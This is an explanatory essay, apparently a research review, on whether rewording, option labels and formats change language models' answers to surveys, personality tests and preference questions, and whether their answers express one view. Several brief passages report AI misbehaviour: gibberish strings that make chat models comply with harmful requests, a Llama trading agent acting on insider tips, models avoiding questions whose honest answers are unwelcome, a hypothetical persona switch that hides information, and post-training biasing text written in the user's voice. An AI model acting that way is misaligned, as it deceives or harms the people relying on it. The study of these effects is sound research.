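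The artifact share exceeded 50% for most items in most models. Personas had almost no influence in the smallest models and more in the larger ones, but even at 14 billion parameters the share stayed above 50% for some items. On the Dark Triad, the median share was between 80% and 100% in most models.

A share above 50% is less striking than it sounds because it compares four sources of artifacts with one persona. If all five mattered equally, the share would be 80%. In the invented case, the persona explains twice as much as any single rewording, and the share is still above half. The personas may also have been too thin. A description of someone's yoga and photography is little evidence of whether they manipulate people, so even a perfect simulation might give all five personas similar answers on the Dark Triad. That would raise the share, but it wouldn't explain why answers to equivalent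 prompts differed by half a step or more.

The versions were also not all equivalent. One says that the photographer sometimes puts off reviewing her finances, while another mentions her "financial struggles" and "the heavy weight of economic pressure". One of the instructions tells the model to answer in a way that matches its description, which could reasonably strengthen the persona. Some of what the study counts as artifact may therefore be a change of speaker. This objection doesn't apply to the option symbols, which carry no information about the photographer. In most of the models, changing the symbols still moved the answers further than rewriting her description did, even though some rewrites changed her circumstances.

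The results may not extend to the models most people use. All 13 models tested were small, and the researchers switched off reasoning in those that had it. They also read the answers from the probabilities of the option symbols, which can differ from what a model writes when it answers freely. Many of the models gave 10% to 15% of their probability to text that wasn't one of the options. That can't fully explain the shifts, because the two largest Qwen models gave little probability to such text and their answers still moved by about 0.6 steps on the Big Five. The study had no human participants, so we can't learn from it how large an artifact share people would have.

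### How much comes from the scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the apparent sensitivity comes from how researchers score the answers. Automatic scoring often compares the probabilities of the option letters or looks for an exact phrase, so it can mark a correct answer wrong because the model worded it differently. They tested seven models with twelve prompt templates on six benchmarks. On a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy under standard scoring ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another model read the full replies and judged whether they were right, the standard deviation fell to half a point.

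This seriously challenges the older results and any study that relies on the probabilities of option letters. But a model's average score can stay stable while its answers to individual questions change. Hua and colleagues also had people mark replies to 300 questions, and the verdict varied across the twelve templates for 27% of the questions and for 48% of the hardest science questions. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that only a minority of models consistently chose the same answer when researchers paraphrased a question.

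Some of those changes would have happened without any rewording. Satla and Nagaraj (2026), in *Labels, Sources and Routes*, allowed for this by also sending each prompt a second time unchanged. They gave 41 models 60 reasoning questions, with new option labels in one version and a new order in another, and tracked which answer each model chose, whatever its label. GPT-4o got 39 of the 50 objective questions right both before and after relabelling. It had changed 11 of its answers, but its score stayed the same because five new mistakes cancelled five corrections. When the prompts were repeated unchanged, it changed four answers.

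The table shows how many more answers changed per 100 questions than in an exact repeat.

| Models | New labels | New order |
|---|---|---|
| 18 models, temperature 0 | 6.7 | 8.2 |
| 10 further models, temperature 0 | 11.8 | 16.6 |
| 13 models, no temperature specified | 0.7 | 0.6 |

Labels and order made almost no difference to the last group's answers. The groups contain different models, so the temperature setting isn't necessarily the reason. The result still shows that a model can answer questions like these without being swayed by the labels.

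In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) found similar stability in six large reasoning models on 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test. Shuffling the options turned a right answer wrong or a wrong one right on only 0.5% to 6.2% of questions, and assigning the model an expert role made no meaningful difference. In two small models, shuffling changed 25% to 30% of results. Much of that change was probably due to random sampling, since those models gave the same answer five times in a row on fewer than half of the questions.

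A strong model can pick the correct answer to a question whatever the format, but a question of taste has no correct answer to keep its choices consistent. Satla and Nagaraj also asked models to pick one of four meaningless labels. One version of Cohere's Command chose "RV" in 47 of 48 valid answers, wherever it appeared, while Grok 3 chose whichever label came first all 50 times. Any choice was acceptable in this test, but similar habits could determine a model's answer to a survey question when the model has no clear preference between the options.

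Format can also change the apparent effect of other text in the prompt. *Reading Too Much into Context* (2026) measured whether text a model was merely exposed to made its later decisions more or less cautious. Three closed models shifted in the expected direction in all six prompt formats, but the effect of negative text on Gemma reversed between some formats.

### Yes to a question and its opposite

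In *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency*, Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues (2026) rewrote yes/no questions by substituting synonyms or antonyms, or by adding phrases that sought agreement. Many of the models they tested said "yes" more often when the wording sought agreement. They were particularly inconsistent when an antonym reversed the question. For example, someone who says yes to "Is the bridge safe?" should say no to "Is the bridge dangerous?"

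A model that says yes to both has no coherent belief about the bridge. It might still be simulating a coherent kind of person, since some people agree with almost anything. The agreeable speaker from the Bayesian account would say yes to both without any change of speaker, and so would a network that had simply learned to start its answers with "yes". Takayama and colleagues found that some of these tendencies were present before post-training, so the Assistant's eagerness to please can't be the only cause.

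### A bad portrayal of the Assistant

*The Persona Selection Model* offers a reply that could cover most of these results. When the network gives an answer that no sensible person would give, it may still be simulating a person, the Assistant, but doing it badly. Marks, Lindsey and Olah apply this to Claude Haiku 4.5's mistaken "No" to "Is 3 + 5 = 8?" They compare the network to an actor with contradictory stage directions, who may give an unbelievable performance while trying to give a good one. Strings of gibberish can make a chat model comply with harmful requests. In their view, the gibberish disrupts the network's portrayal of the Assistant, much as getting an author drunk might make a character behave strangely.

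This is a plausible account of the option symbols. The simulated photographer could have a steady view of how talkative she is, and the network could fail only at the last step, when it has to express "neutral" as "III". But accepting this defence means accepting that the speaker hasn't changed. If the new answer is an error in the portrayal, it isn't evidence of what any persona believes.

If limited ability causes the slips, they should become rarer as models improve. The larger models in Ku's study were stable, which fits this prediction. Schwager and colleagues' results fit it only partly, because equivalent prompts gave more similar answers in the larger Llama and Qwen models but less similar ones in the larger Ministral and Gemma models. If label effects persisted in models that could reliably match every symbol to its meaning, limited ability would no longer be a good explanation.

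The defence could explain any result, because answers that suit a person would count as good portrayals and all others as bad ones. Marks and colleagues do say what would count against their view. In their example, a character gets the boiling point of water wrong, and the mistake is a problem only if the line serves some purpose other than portraying the character, such as sending readers a coded message.

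One of their own experiments comes close to this. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 complete a message in which a user was tossing a coin. The user would give the Assistant a harmless probability problem if the coin landed heads, and ask for help poisoning a city's water if it landed tails. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. A faithful portrayal of someone reporting a coin toss should make the two equally likely, as the base model typically did across many versions of the test. The Assistant's preferences seem to have influenced what the model wrote as the user. Marks and colleagues don't think observations like this settle how much of a model's behaviour personas explain.

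A preference for the letter A serves no obvious purpose, so by their standard it isn't evidence against their general claim. Almost no formatting effect would count as evidence against it, so the claim is hard to test with experiments on wording.

Their trick-question explanation of "Is 3 + 5 = 8?" is easier to test. Someone could replace "yes" and "no" with the options "A: correct" and "B: incorrect", then swap the letters. An Assistant who suspects a trick should still tend to choose "incorrect", whichever letter it has. If that tendency disappeared, the error would look more like a habit of starting with the word "No".

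## Whether answers under different wordings express one view

What someone reports as a chat model's view of rent control may depend on how they worded the question. Asking in several ways helps only if the answers have something in common. The simplest case is a model with no assigned role, which should answer as the Assistant every time.

A person with a settled view on euthanasia should give the same answer when someone rephrases the question. Their answers to related questions should be mostly consistent, so if they find euthanasia morally acceptable, they will probably want it to be legal. Their survey answers should match what they would argue in conversation, and any decision they have to make about euthanasia should match what they said.

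Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, measured all of these except the match between words and decisions, and added agreement across translations. They treat consistency as necessary for having a value. It isn't sufficient, because a program that always printed "yes" would give the same answer to every paraphrase, and its answers would conflict only when a question had the opposite meaning.

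### Political questions and their paraphrases

In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) used the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire that places people on a left-right economic scale and a libertarian-authoritarian social scale. Each of its 62 propositions has four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. When the researchers showed ten models the options without requiring a choice, four never picked one. Of 100 sampled replies without a choice, 95 emphasized the model's inability to express an opinion, and 63 contained arguments for both sides.

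Most earlier studies had told models to choose an answer. Röttger and colleagues did the same with GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, which usually complied, and asked for an opinion on each of 62 propositions in ten almost identical ways. GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers on 23 of the propositions and Mistral 7B on 14. For instance, GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view".

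The researchers then asked for blog posts and opinion pieces that took a clear stance. GPT-3.5 reversed its usual multiple-choice answer on 19 propositions and Mistral on 23, and all of these reversals went from agreeing to disagreeing. If the models had picked opinions at random, some reversals should have gone the other way. A habit of agreeing in questionnaires or of disagreeing in essays would produce this pattern without reflecting a political view.

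Yet all ten phrasings placed both models in the left-libertarian quarter of the political compass. Within that quarter, rephrasing could move a model further than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a similar result by David Rozado, who found that models leaned in the same political direction across different tests. So a model can have a fairly stable overall leaning even if some of its answers change with the wording.

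Moore and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion. They used GPT-4 to generate about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics, and scored how much a model's answers differed. A score of 0 means the answers always match, and the worst possible score when a question has two options is about 0.46. The table shows their scores for related questions on the same topic.

| Respondent | Average | Steadiest topic | Least steady topic |
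|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.29 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3 70B, post-trained | 0.19 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3 70B, base | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.20 |

The post-trained model was very consistent on women's rights and very inconsistent on euthanasia, and people showed a similar contrast. However, the comparison favors the models because Moore and colleagues used each model's probabilities but had only one answer per question from each person. If a model's probability of "yes" falls from 60% to 40%, it scores as slightly inconsistent, but a person whose leaning shifts by the same amount may switch from "yes" to "no" and seem to have reversed completely.

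The base model's low score is also weaker evidence of a view than it looks. A model that gives "yes" and "no" equal probability on every question is perfectly consistent by this measure, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that base models come close to an even split on survey questions. A fixed mixture of speakers who disagree with one another would also score as well as one speaker with firm opinions.

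The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Moore and colleagues made their claim about models with at least 34 billion parameters and averaged the size of the differences between answers, while Röttger and colleagues counted every proposition on which any phrasing changed the answer. Röttger and colleagues' propositions were also mostly controversial, and Moore and colleagues found that chat models are less consistent on controversial topics.

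Newer models haven't clearly solved the problem. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) scores models on how consistent their replies to pairs of politically opposed prompts are in sentiment and helpfulness. The average score was 40.8% for GPT-4, 64.7% for GPT-5, 43.0% for GPT-5.2 and 57.2% for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 51.8% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 56.6%. But a low score doesn't show that a model lacks a view, because a speaker with firm politics would also treat the two sides differently.

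### Rankings that grow more coherent

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used decision theory to study this question in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and had 23 models choose between pairs of them. They repeated each question and swapped the order of the options.

One sign of incoherence is a cycle, in which a model prefers the parrot to a kayak, the kayak to a painting and the painting to the parrot. If a model chose by tossing a coin, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a cycle. In the largest models, the figure was below 1%. Larger models' choices also fitted better with a single scale of value, on which each outcome x has an average value μ and some random variation σ:

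P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

Φ turns a number into a probability, giving 50% at 0, about 84% at 1 and 98% at 2. The larger the gap between two outcomes relative to the random variation, the more reliably the model picks the better one.

These average values barely changed in GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini when the researchers rephrased the questions, translated them into six other languages, added typos, relabelled the options or put software code before the question. The formula shows how a model's averages can be this stable while its individual answers contradict each other, as GPT-3.5's did about sex outside marriage.

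Suppose σ is 1 for every outcome, and a rewording reduces the gap between two outcomes by 0.4. If the gap was 3, the probability that the model chooses the outcome it originally favored falls from 98% to 97%. If the gap was 0.2, the probability falls from 56% to 44%, so the model now usually chooses the other outcome. A list of 500 outcomes, some wonderful and some terrible, contains many wide gaps, so its overall order can stay largely the same even if a rewording reverses many of the close choices. A questionnaire about controversial issues probably contains more close choices.

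### When the model may decline to choose

From GPT-4o's choices, Mazeika and colleagues calculated that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o about the same countries on two rating scales. With a four-point scale that had no neutral answer, it ranked some countries above others. With a five-point scale that included "No preference", it chose that answer in 100% of the comparisons.

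Khan and colleagues conclude that the ranking was largely a product of the forced choice. But GPT-4o could have a weak preference that appears only when it has to choose, much as someone who says they don't mind where they sit may still usually take the window seat. It could also have learned in post-training that the Assistant should value all lives equally, and give that answer whenever it is available. The neutral answer is the better one to report for predicting how GPT-4o will answer when someone asks, but the ranking may matter more if a system gives it no way to abstain.

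The neutral option can also help test whether the preference for the letter A is a prompt artifact, as it looked in the previous section. Mazeika and colleagues argue that models forced to choose express indifference by always picking A or always picking B. They found that a single scale of value fits the choices much better after averaging over both option orders. But averaging removes the letter habit whether or not it expresses indifference, so the fit would improve either way. If the habit does express indifference, it should largely disappear once the model can choose a neutral option.

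Most of Khan and colleagues' experiments concerned cultural values. They gave five models 180 questions from international surveys, reversing the order of the options or asking for the text of an answer instead of its number. These changes often shifted the answers by more than the standard deviation between 15 countries in the human data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. A researcher could therefore mistake an effect of the question's format for a difference between cultures.

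Khan and colleagues also had the models compare cover letters that expressed opposing values, such as individualism and collectivism. Preferences between letters with a long-term and a short-term outlook changed sharply when the prompt asked for reasons first. They changed less, but still significantly, when the prompt described the model as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. Khan and colleagues consider these roles a trivial variation. But a role is evidence about who is answering, so the changes across roles could come from the model simulating a different person.

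### Stated values and actual choices

People often say one thing and do another, and researchers have looked for a similar gap in models. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested 24 models on 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy and creativity. They asked each model which of two values mattered more, and separately had it choose an action in 3,000 dilemmas where values conflicted. They compared the two resulting rankings of the values using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones.

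When Llama 3.1 405B had to choose every time, the correlation between its answers to abstract questions and its choices in dilemmas was about 0.2. The correlation rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer "depends" or "equal preference" to the abstract questions but still had to choose in the dilemmas. Allowing those answers removed the comparisons in which it had no firm preference. When models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them. They declined so often that too few choices remained for a reliable ranking, so this result doesn't mean that their choices contradicted their stated preferences.

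Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's own ranking of the values into its system prompt. This didn't reliably bring the model's choices closer to the ranking, and in the Claude models it moved them further away. If the ranking described a settled character, adding it to the prompt should not have moved the choices away from it.

The dilemmas were still hypothetical. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between two tasks and then start on the one they chose. More capable models had stronger preferences and fewer preference cycles, as Mazeika and colleagues had found with hypothetical outcomes. Models also tended to avoid questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. The study estimates that they would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14% of the time. An Assistant that claims to value honesty could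 easily have this preference without stating it.

Several models also strongly favoured one of the two option positions, a bias that Wang and colleagues estimated and removed. The study did not test whether a model keeps its preferences when someone rewords the choice. It cites other research from 2026 that found models' choices were only moderately coherent and their behaviour often diverged from the values they reported.

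*Minor Wording Changes Produce Major Shifts in AI Behavior*, from the Aithos Foundation, tests whether rewording a single scenario changes a model's choices. The model acts as a trading agent for a struggling company and receives a tip about a secret merger. The researchers wrote 36 versions of the scenario and ran each one 300 times on seven models. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B never traded on the tip. For Llama 3.3 70B, the highest and lowest rates of trading on the tip across versions were 88.7 percentage points apart.

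Some of those versions changed more than the wording. One complete rewrite renamed the trading agent from "Alpha" to "Gekko", the surname of the corrupt financier in the film *Wall Street*, which is a strong hint about what kind of trader to simulate. The effect of the company's name is harder to explain this way. Llama traded illegally in 88.3% of runs when its employer was Phoenix Asset Management and in 43.0% when it was Meridian Partners. The GPT and Claude models were steady in this scenario, but as Aithos acknowledges, that doesn't show they are steady in general. Their preference against insider trading may have been too strong for any rewording to reverse.

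### Personality scores

In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (AAAI 2026), Tosato, Helbling and colleagues studied the two personality questionnaires that Schwager and colleagues used. They ran each questionnaire in 250 random question orders and wrote 100 paraphrases of every item. Larger models gave steadier answers, but even for models with over 400 billion parameters, the standard deviation of an answer was more than 0.3 on a five-point scale.

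They call this substantial instability. A respondent who gave the same answer nine times out of ten, and an answer one point higher the other time, would also have a standard deviation of 0.3. To judge whether the models are unusual, we would need to know how much people's answers vary across the same reorderings, but the study compares the models only with average human scores. Some of the larger models' stability may come from their extreme scores, because an answer near the end of a scale has less room to vary.

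Question order affected the answers because the earlier questions and answers stayed in the prompt. On the Bayesian account, a model's previous answers are evidence about who is speaking, so a different order could lead to a slightly different version of the Assistant. This would explain why keeping the earlier answers made models with fewer than 50 billion parameters less steady, but not why it made the four larger models steadier, unless the larger models' earlier answers were mostly evidence of the same speaker whatever the order.

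Having models reason before answering generally made their scores vary more. The researchers suggest that models produced a different justification on each run and then followed it to a different answer. A respondent with a settled personality could also give different justifications each time, but they should all lead to much the same answer.

### What models say about themselves

Models' reports about themselves raise the same problem, and often can't be checked against any outside fact. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published with the model in 2026, includes automated interviews with the model about its own circumstances. *Section 5*, a set of online notes on that part of the card, reports that the model was more consistent than earlier generations and less influenced by interviewers who tried to lead it. It rated its feelings as mildly negative in 43.2% of cases.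 In 83% of the interviews, its answers included a warning that its training might have made its self-reports unreliable.

*Claude Opus 5*, by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, summarises Anthropic's findings for a later model. The model described its circumstances in mildly positive terms and, 97% of the time, described its own reports as unreliable. That warning is also a self-report, so repeating it consistently doesn't make it accurate.

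A model could also answer consistently because it was trained on the answer. Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 3*, writes that Claude Opus 4.7 responded to questions about its welfare as if it had been trained on how to respond to them. A trained answer would be very steady across wordings, whatever else was going on in the network. Mowshowitz also doubts that an obvious welfare interview brings out the "true" model, because the same model might answer very differently in another context. He reports that people who used Claude Opus 4.8 in different circumstances met very different versions of it. These are a commentator's impressions, not measurements, but the interviews do leave open what a model that resists a leading interviewer would say about itself while writing a poem or fixing code.

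### Whose view it could be

Even if a model gave the same answer about rent control under every wording and acted on it, it would still be unclear whose view this was, if anyone's. The view could belong to the Assistant or to the network that simulates the Assistant, or the answer could be part of a performance and not something anyone believes. Shanahan and colleagues' description of role play all the way down fits the last possibility best, at least for base models.

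Röttger and colleagues think post-training matters because it gives a model default positions that researchers can try to measure. They place the models they tested somewhere between a stable persona and a range of possible characters. The models gave the same answer to some propositions under every phrasing, but on others, asking again was more like sampling from a wider distribution of opinions.

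*The Persona Selection Model* describes several possible relationships between the network and the Assistant. At one extreme, the network is like an operating system running a simulation, and any aims belong to the simulated characters. Someone who fully understood the Assistant could then predict what the chat system would do. At the other extreme, the network is an alien creature, a "shoggoth", that plays the Assistant for its own reasons and could stop. Even perfectly consistent answers from the Assistant might then reveal little about what the network would do.

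An intermediate possibility is that post-training creates a simple mechanism for choosing which persona speaks. Marks, Lindsey and Olah imagine a network that can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The network could learn to simulate a version of Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up, who would truthfully say he didn't know. In the second case, the chat system would hide information even though none of its characters was dishonest.

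If wording controlled a switch like this, each answer could be sincere even though the answers together did not express one view. Asking only about the Olympics would not reveal the switch, because Bob and a lying Alice would give the same denial. Asking about another 2024 event in the same conversation might reveal it, since a lying Alice would answer but Bob wouldn't know the answer.

There may also be a humanlike actor behind the Assistant, or the network may be simulating a whole story whose plot affects what the Assistant does. Marks and colleagues don't claim to know which picture is right. Wang and colleagues avoid this question by defining a preference as a disposition to choose one thing over another, which doesn't require anyone to hold it. This definition is enough to predict choices under the conditions tested, but it gives no reason to expect the same disposition when the network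 is writing as someone else.

### A coin toss in the user's message

The coin-toss experiment from the previous section tests that case, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 was completing the user's message when it strongly favoured the result that led to the harmless task. That example was one of 50 prompts, in which Marks and colleagues paired five tasks that the model tends to prefer with five that it tends to avoid. Across these prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a substantially higher probability to the preferred outcome, and its base model typically did not. A bias towards the word "heads" can't explain the overall result, because heads stood for the preferred task in half the prompts and the avoided task in the other half.

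So post-training changed what the network wrote in the user's voice. This counts against the strictest version of the operating-system view, in which a post-trained network still only predicts plausible text, but it doesn't establish that the network has wishes of its own. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may carry over to the other characters the network writes, or that the network has learned to predict stories in which events go the way the Assistant would like.

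A more limited explanation is that the network avoids text that leads towards harm. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the start of a numbered list of instructions for making anthrax, with no user or Assistant involved, it always changed the subject. The operating-system view can allow for a simple filter of this kind. Repeating the coin test with two harmless tasks would help distinguish a filter from a preference. For example, Wang and colleagues found that models strongly prefer explaining a concept to recommending a product. If the coin still favoured the explanation, a filter against harm could not be the reason.

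The Assistant's influence on other text also seems to have limits. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it treated the request as part of a data file and continued the file. But if some of the Assistant's preferences do carry over to other characters, someone who asks for the opinions of a simulated survey respondent, such as a retired teacher in Ohio, might get some of the Assistant's opinions as well.

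### How to report a model's view

Röttger and colleagues recommend local claims about a model's opinions, meaning claims limited to the setting that was tested. The following procedure produces such a claim.

1. Fix the intended speaker. If it is the Assistant, use the same system prompt, or none, every time.
2. Write several paraphrases before looking at any answers. Khan and colleagues recommend registering such plans in advance, so that researchers can't choose the wording that gives the most striking result.
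3. Present the options equally often in each order, and run a version that also offers "no preference" or "it depends".
4. Include a neutral question and one with the opposite meaning, and ask for some answers in free text.
5. Sample each version many times. With 100 answers, a model that is evenly divided will usually say "yes" between 40 and 60 times.
6. Report the result for each wording and the spread between them, along with the average.

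The last step matters because very different models can have the same average. Suppose three models each answer four questions about rent control 100 times. The table shows the percentage of answers implying that rent control helps tenants, which for the last two questions are the "no" answers.

| Question | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does rent control help tenants? | 52 | 90 | 92 |
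| Are tenants better off with rent control? | 48 | 90 | 8 |
| Does rent control hurt tenants? | 49 | 10 | 90 |
| Are tenants worse off with rent control? | 51 | 10 | 10 |
| Average | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Model A's answers are evenly divided under every wording. Model B says "yes" 90% of the time whatever the question, so its answers show a tendency to agree and don't reveal a view of rent control. Model C gives opposite answers when the question uses "help" and when it uses "better off", and under each wording it keeps the same position when the question is reversed.

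It is possible to calculate how much of the variation in a model's answers comes from the wording. If p is the proportion of answers in favour under one wording, and p̄ is the average of these proportions, then

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p

The left side is the total variation. The first term on the right is the variation among repeated answers to the same wording, and the second is the variation between wordings. Model B's total is 0.25, of which 0.09 comes from repetition and 0.16 (64%) from wording. Wording accounts for about 67% of the variation for Model C and close to zero for Model A. More samples would make these figures more precise but would not bring B's or C's answers closer together.

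This calculation can't distinguish B from C or explain why C changes its answer. "Better off" might have suggested a comparison with a city that builds more housing, so the same speaker was answering a different question. Or it might have made the model more likely to answer as an economist. The test described earlier, of following each wording with neutral questions on other subjects, would help decide between these explanations.
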